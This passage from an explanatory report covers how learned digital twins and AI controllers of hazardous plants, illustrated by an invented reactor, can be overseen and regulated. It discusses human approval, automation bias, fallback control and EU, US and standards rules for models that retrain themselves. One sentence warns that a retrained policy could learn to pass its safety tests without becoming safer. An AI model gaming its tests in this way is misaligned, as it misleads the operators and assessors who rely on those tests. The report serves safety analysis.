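| 92 °C | 11.3 minutes | 4.6 minutes |

At 92 °C, a careful operator might spend six minutes on the diagnosis because the display seems to show that 11 are available. The reactor would shut down before the operator finished. The model's error would have affected both the AI's choice of action and the operator's judgement of urgency, so the operator would not be an independent check.

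A display can also mislead even when every number on it is correct. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the failure is beyond control. A clean reactor needs 0.3 points of extra coolant to stay at 83 °C, and the fouled reactor of day 225 needs 3 points. An operator who watched only the temperature would see 83 °C throughout, but a display that compared the coolant flow with its normal value would show the tenfold increase in extra coolant.

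For this reason, Bainbridge favoured showing the most important measurements on displays wired directly to the instruments, and the detail on computer screens. CISA similarly suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors, such as those for temperature and vibration, and against their own senses. For the reactor, a second thermometer with its own dial would cost little. It would reveal a faulty reading but would not correct the countdown, so the operator would also need a printed table of intervention times that engineers had measured on the plant or calculated with a more accurate model.

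### Should people approve every consequential action?

Supporters of human approval argue that a person can recognise circumstances the designers didn't foresee. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls the variability of human behaviour an indispensable asset, although designers often treat it as a source of error. Approval may also keep people alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots did a simulated task in which a computer found and identified targets. They responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did everything. CISA advises plant owners to limit an AI's active control without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It adds that taking part in decisions keeps operators in practice for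 emergencies.

Critics reply that approval is often only nominal. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), which is mainly about decisions by people such as judges and doctors, argues that a person can remain formally responsible while the system shapes what they notice and how confident they feel. If the reactor's AI made one dangerous proposal a month, the operators would have to find it among 43,200. Checking also takes effort that operators may need elsewhere. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. On this view, people should use their authority where they have time to think, by setting design limits and approving model updates and changes of operating mode.

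The pilot experiment supports approval less than it first appears to, because it measured how quickly pilots responded, not whether they would have refused to fire at a wrong target. The medical studies measured how people handled wrong advice, and their results support the critics. But moving authority to the design stage doesn't remove automation bias. An engineer who approved an 89 °C setpoint limit because it had passed every test in the twin would make the same mistake as an operator who approved the setpoint itself, and the engineer's mistake would last longer.

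Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the person can tell a bad proposal from a good one in the time available, using information independent of the twin. Approval is a real safeguard if they can, but otherwise it mainly determines who gets the blame. CISA's advice allows for a compromise in which safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state trigger a human decision. The reactor's AI could adjust the coolant by itself near 83 °C but would need approval to start a new batch or raise the setpoint.

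### Slow, medium and fast systems

| System | Time to intervene | Most useful human role |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, such as setpoints for the next shift or fortnightly insulin settings | Hours or days | Approve each important change, using evidence from outside the twin |
| Medium, such as a reactor that has lost its extra coolant | Minutes | Diagnose the fault and choose what to do next, after an automatic first response |
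| Fast, such as a fusion plasma | Milliseconds | Approve plans, limits and models before the run |

For slow systems, there is good reason to require human approval but little evidence that approval is enough. Having more time helps only if people use it to check the suggestion independently. The radiologists mostly followed the wrong suggestions even though they were reading still images.

There is less evidence for medium-speed systems. The formaldehyde experiment suggests that AI advice can speed up the response to a simple fault but may help little during a flood of alarms. Its participants were mostly students, so experienced operators might have done better with or without the AI. Since the invented reactor can go from its operating limit to its trip in under five minutes, it would be unwise to make a human diagnosis the first response.

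In fast systems, human reaction time largely determines what operators can oversee. Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if no such response is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. People can still have real authority over a fast system before it runs, as researchers at TCV did with their ramp-down schedules.

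### Displays, drills and handovers

Alarm prioritisation has some experimental support from the formaldehyde plant. Another study, *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), tested when an AI should help pilots decide where to divert an aircraft. It compared a system that recommended diversions with one that supported the pilots continuously as they gathered information. The 32 professional pilots decided faster with both continuous support and recommendations, and continuous support encouraged them to think beyond what the system could assess. A reactor display designed this way would highlight a rising coolant flow during the shift, before proposing a setpoint change.

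Bainbridge suggested drills in which operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She based this on research on skill and memory rather than on a trial of the rule itself. Drills should include wrong proposals from the AI, because otherwise operators only practise accepting correct ones. The simulator is a better place for this training, because Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting the system if computer failures were faked to keep them alert. The simulator must not use the twin's surrogate, or operators would learn to approve the unsafe 89 °C setpoint.

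Drills can also test whether operator approval works. If an operator caught all of 20 independent wrong proposals, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, which leaves too much uncertainty to use approval as a last line of defence. But eight misses out of 20 would be enough to show that the plant could not rely on it.

The handover rules tested in the plasma and pendulum experiments transferred control between two machines. Handing control to a person is harder, because the person first needs to understand what the process is doing. In the reactor, the fallback controller could take over first. If the coolant still worked, the controller would lower the temperature from 92 °C to 89.6 °C within a minute and then keep lowering it. The operator could then look for the cause of the problem without a deadline, and would return control to the AI only after finding it.

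## What do regulators and standards require?

Few laws mention digital twins. Regulators write rules for particular uses and their hazards, so a surrogate that only forecasts next month's coolant costs may be almost unregulated. The same surrogate falls under chemical-safety law if it sets a reactor's coolant flow, and a similar model that adjusts an insulin pump falls under medical-device law. Some of the most specific documents are advisory, and several binding rules do not apply yet.

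### Advice for plant owners

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies. The guidance is voluntary and imposes no requirements, according to its disclaimer.

The agencies treat AI that makes recommendations differently from AI that acts on equipment. A plant can put recommendations through its existing process for approving changes. The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

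They recommend that the plant push data out to the AI, and that any data going to a business network pass one way through a storage area that the owner audits. The logs should record the AI's actions under a separate identity so that an investigator can tell its commands from an operator's.

Owners should also set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. The plant's safety procedures should cover the new ways the system can fail and how to bypass or replace the AI.

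The guidance gives no numbers for these thresholds, and they are easy to set badly. Suppose the invented reactor returned to its fallback controller whenever the one-minute forecast error stayed above 0.5 °C. The surrogate's error is only 0.36 °C at the 92 °C operating limit, so the AI would stay in control up to that limit. The plant would also need a temperature threshold, such as 86 °C.

### What the EU counts as a safety component

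The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Among AI systems that companies may sell, those classed as "high-risk" face the strictest requirements. These include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Some AI in regulated products is also high-risk. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by listed EU laws, or be such a product itself, and that the product must need an independent assessment.

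In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus, amended the Act and clarified what a safety component is. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or optimising performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

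That exception matters for twins because many of them optimise dangerous processes. The reactor's controller may be meant to save coolant, but if it fails, the reactor can overheat. The amended text does not settle whether a failure "would endanger" anyone when an independent trip is in place to prevent harm.

Draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* suggest that other safeguards affect whether an AI system is classed as high-risk. A tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. An AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but one that only analyses traffic flow is not.

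Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown, but not if it flags anomalies for an operator to check and merely "enriches" the decision. The same tool could fit both descriptions. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. It accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability but considers the link to harm indirect, even though operators may act on the forecasts.

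The invented reactor might not be high-risk under the Act, since chemical plants are not on the list of critical infrastructure, but the AI could still qualify as a safety component of regulated equipment, such as a pressure vessel. If it doesn't, the main rules would come from chemical-safety law, which applies with or without AI. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to review their safety arrangements before a change that could significantly affect major-accident hazards. In the United States, the process-safety rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires covered employers to assess and authorise changes to a process's technology, equipment or procedures before making them.

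### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context, but a person need not approve every action. A fast controller could therefore comply if it has preset limits and a way for people to stop it.

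The stop button has to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. For the reactor, switching off the AI could leave the coolant valve closed while the temperature rose, so the button would have to hand control to the fallback controller. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had years of training in reading images, and there is little evidence that a warning about bias would have corrected them.

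These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union moved the start date for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It attributed the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready, so companies should not plan on a further extension.

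A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives owners a reason to install a twin early and leave its design alone. The amended Act does not specify whether retraining alone counts as a significant design change.

### Machinery

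The original AI Act would have required manufacturers of high-risk AI for machinery, including robots, to meet both its own requirements and those of the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027. The omnibus removed most of this overlap. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

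The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those on human oversight, logging, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

Until then, the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning systems will apply. An independent body must assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot's safety filter therefore could not reduce its own 5 cm clearance, even after months of operation without a collision.

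### Medicine, aviation and nuclear power

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for approving model updates in advance. The procedure, called a predetermined change control plan, is for AI in medical devices, and the FDA described it in final guidance in December 2024. The agency's separate 2023 guidance on the credibility of simulations, which draws on V&V 40, covers models built from physical or biological mechanisms but not stand-alone machine-learning models.

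A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The guidance allows for automatic updates and for updates that differ between devices, which would suit a twin fitted to each patient. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

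Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 the two work as a team, and at level 3 the AI acts largely by itself. Its 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2 and assumes that the model is trained offline and is frozen when EASA approves it. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The AI Act applies to aviation only indirectly, because EU lawmakers must take its requirements for high-risk AI into account when they write aviation rules.

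The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and regulates nuclear plants. Its strategic plan for 2023–2027 describes four levels of AI, from giving people insight to full autonomy, but these levels are a planning aid and do not authorize any use of AI. The rule 10 CFR 50.59 has more practical effect. It lets a plant change its equipment or procedures without the NRC's prior approval only if an evaluation shows, among other things, that the change would increase the likelihood of an accident no more than minimally and would not create the possibility of a new type of accident. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations by November 2026, so the details may change.

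The FDA can compare a device's results across thousands of patients, but serious nuclear accidents are so rare that nobody could learn from experience whether a retrained model had made them slightly more likely. The NRC therefore has good reason to demand more evidence than the FDA does before a change.

### Technical standards

Standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding, but they often determine what an assessor expects to see. CISA and its partners warn that existing international AI standards mostly suit office IT and not industrial control. The main documents for twins each cover part of the problem:

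| Document | Status | Relevance to a learned twin |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second edition from 2010, with a third in preparation in 2025 | Sets requirements for safety functions, including their integrity levels |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report from 2024 | Classifies the ways in which AI can affect a safety function |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In draft in 2025 | Intended to add requirements, guidance and examples |
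| ISO 23247 | First four parts published in 2021 | Gives a common architecture for twins in manufacturing |
| NIST IR 8356 | Final version from February 2025 | Discusses the security and trustworthiness of twins |

For SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists both AI-based fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself after a fault, as "not recommended". Engineers can still use these techniques, but they have to justify doing so.

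TR 5469 separates AI that carries out a safety function from AI that could only affect one indirectly, and from AI that is isolated well enough to have no effect on it. The reactor's trip has its own thermometer and hardware, but the AI controller still places extra demands on the trip when it runs the reactor closer to its limit. An assessor who looked only at the wiring would miss those demands and might put the controller in the last group. ISO 23247 and NIST IR 8356 help organise and secure a twin, but following them does not show that its forecasts are accurate enough for control.

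### May a twin that retrains itself keep control?

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Recital 128* gives the example of a change in software architecture that may affect compliance. Under *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

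The answer therefore depends on the regulator, and often on what the manufacturer planned:

| Rules | Who assesses the first version? | May the twin retrain itself without fresh approval? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance | The owner, voluntarily | There is no approval to renew, but owners should validate updates in simulation first |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | The provider | Yes, if the provider planned and assessed the changes at the start |
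| EU Machinery Regulation | An independent body, for safety components that learn | Only within the limits in the manufacturer's risk assessment |
| FDA | The FDA | Yes, within an authorised plan |
| EASA's guidance | EASA | It offers no route, because it assumes a frozen model |
| NRC | The NRC | Only if the plant's evaluation shows that the change needs no approval |
| OSHA's process-safety rule | The employer | The employer has to review any change that the rule covers |

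The AI Act lets providers of AI for critical infrastructure carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the company that sets the limits on retraining also judges whether they are safe. The FDA, by contrast, reviews the limits in a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale.

Limits on refitting also have to be narrower than engineers might expect. Suppose the reactor's engineers have corrected the surrogate's self-heating factor to 1.05, and their plan lets the twin refit it between 1.02 and 1.08. At 1.02, the twin would again accept the unsafe 89 °C setpoint. An assessor would therefore have to test the least conservative model the plan allows, as well as the current one. A better plan might let the factor rise automatically but require an engineer's approval before it falls.

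A neural-network policy is harder to limit in this way, because a range for each of its thousands of weights would be little help in predicting its behavior. Its plan would have to specify tests that every new version must pass, including cases close to the plant's limits. The tests should be kept out of training, or the policy could learn to pass them without becoming safer.

Freezing the model avoids these difficulties, but the model becomes outdated as the plant changes. By day 100, fouling has reduced the effect of each point of coolant from 0.50 to 0.30 °C. If the reactor's safety filter still used the equation for the clean plant and the AI kept proposing no extra coolant, the filter would let the reactor settle at 94.4 °C, well above its operating limit and only 0.6 °C below the trip. A frozen model therefore needs an expiry date or regular inspection, and its approval should lapse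 if it no longer matches the plant.

Retraining is easiest to justify for components that a separate safeguard can overrule. If the filter is accurate and the AI cannot change it, even a badly retrained controller can't push the reactor past 92 °C. An assessor could then approve retraining of the controller without examining every future version, and require new approval only for changes to the filter. This argument is much weaker for a twin that advises on setpoints, because an operator may follow bad advice and no filter checks what would happen if the coolant later failed.

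### Who is answerable?

A twin may involve a plant operator, a vendor and a developer who trained the model inside it. The AI Act gives most duties to the provider, the company that markets the system or puts it into service under its own name. This is usually the vendor, but a plant operator that builds its own twin is both the provider and the "deployer", the Act's term for the user. AIOTI's *Response Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* (2025) summarises the deployer's duties as correct use, human oversight, monitoring and, in some cases, informing affected people.

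Retraining can shift these duties. If the reactor's operator substantially modifies a high-risk system outside the vendor's plan, the operator becomes its provider and must assess it. The European Union strengthened the original provider's obligations in such cases. The original provider must supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. It can avoid these obligations by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

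The model's developer has fewer direct duties. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and access it will give, but the rule exempts free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose AI models. A pretrained physics model such as Poseidon would probably not count as general-purpose, so a vendor that built on an open version might have no right to help from the model's developers and would have to find its weaknesses alone.

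Other laws put responsibility on whoever controls the hazard. A chemical plant's operator remains responsible for process safety even if a vendor's model caused the error, and a nuclear plant's licence holder answers to the NRC. A medical device manufacturer answers to the FDA for the changes in its plan.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise through updates or continued learning under its control. Injured people can claim compensation under the directive, but it does not cover damage to property used only for business. If a bad update ruined the reactor without hurting anyone, the operator's claim against the vendor would depend mainly on their contract and national law.

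The contract also determines whether the operator can meet its own duties. CISA and its partners advise buyers to require a list of the software components, details of where the vendor hosts its models, and a warning if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice. The operator should also be able to switch off AI features and ask whether the system works without a constant connection to the vendor. Without such terms, a vendor could change the reactor's surrogate, and the operator would be answerable for a model that nobody at the plant had tested.
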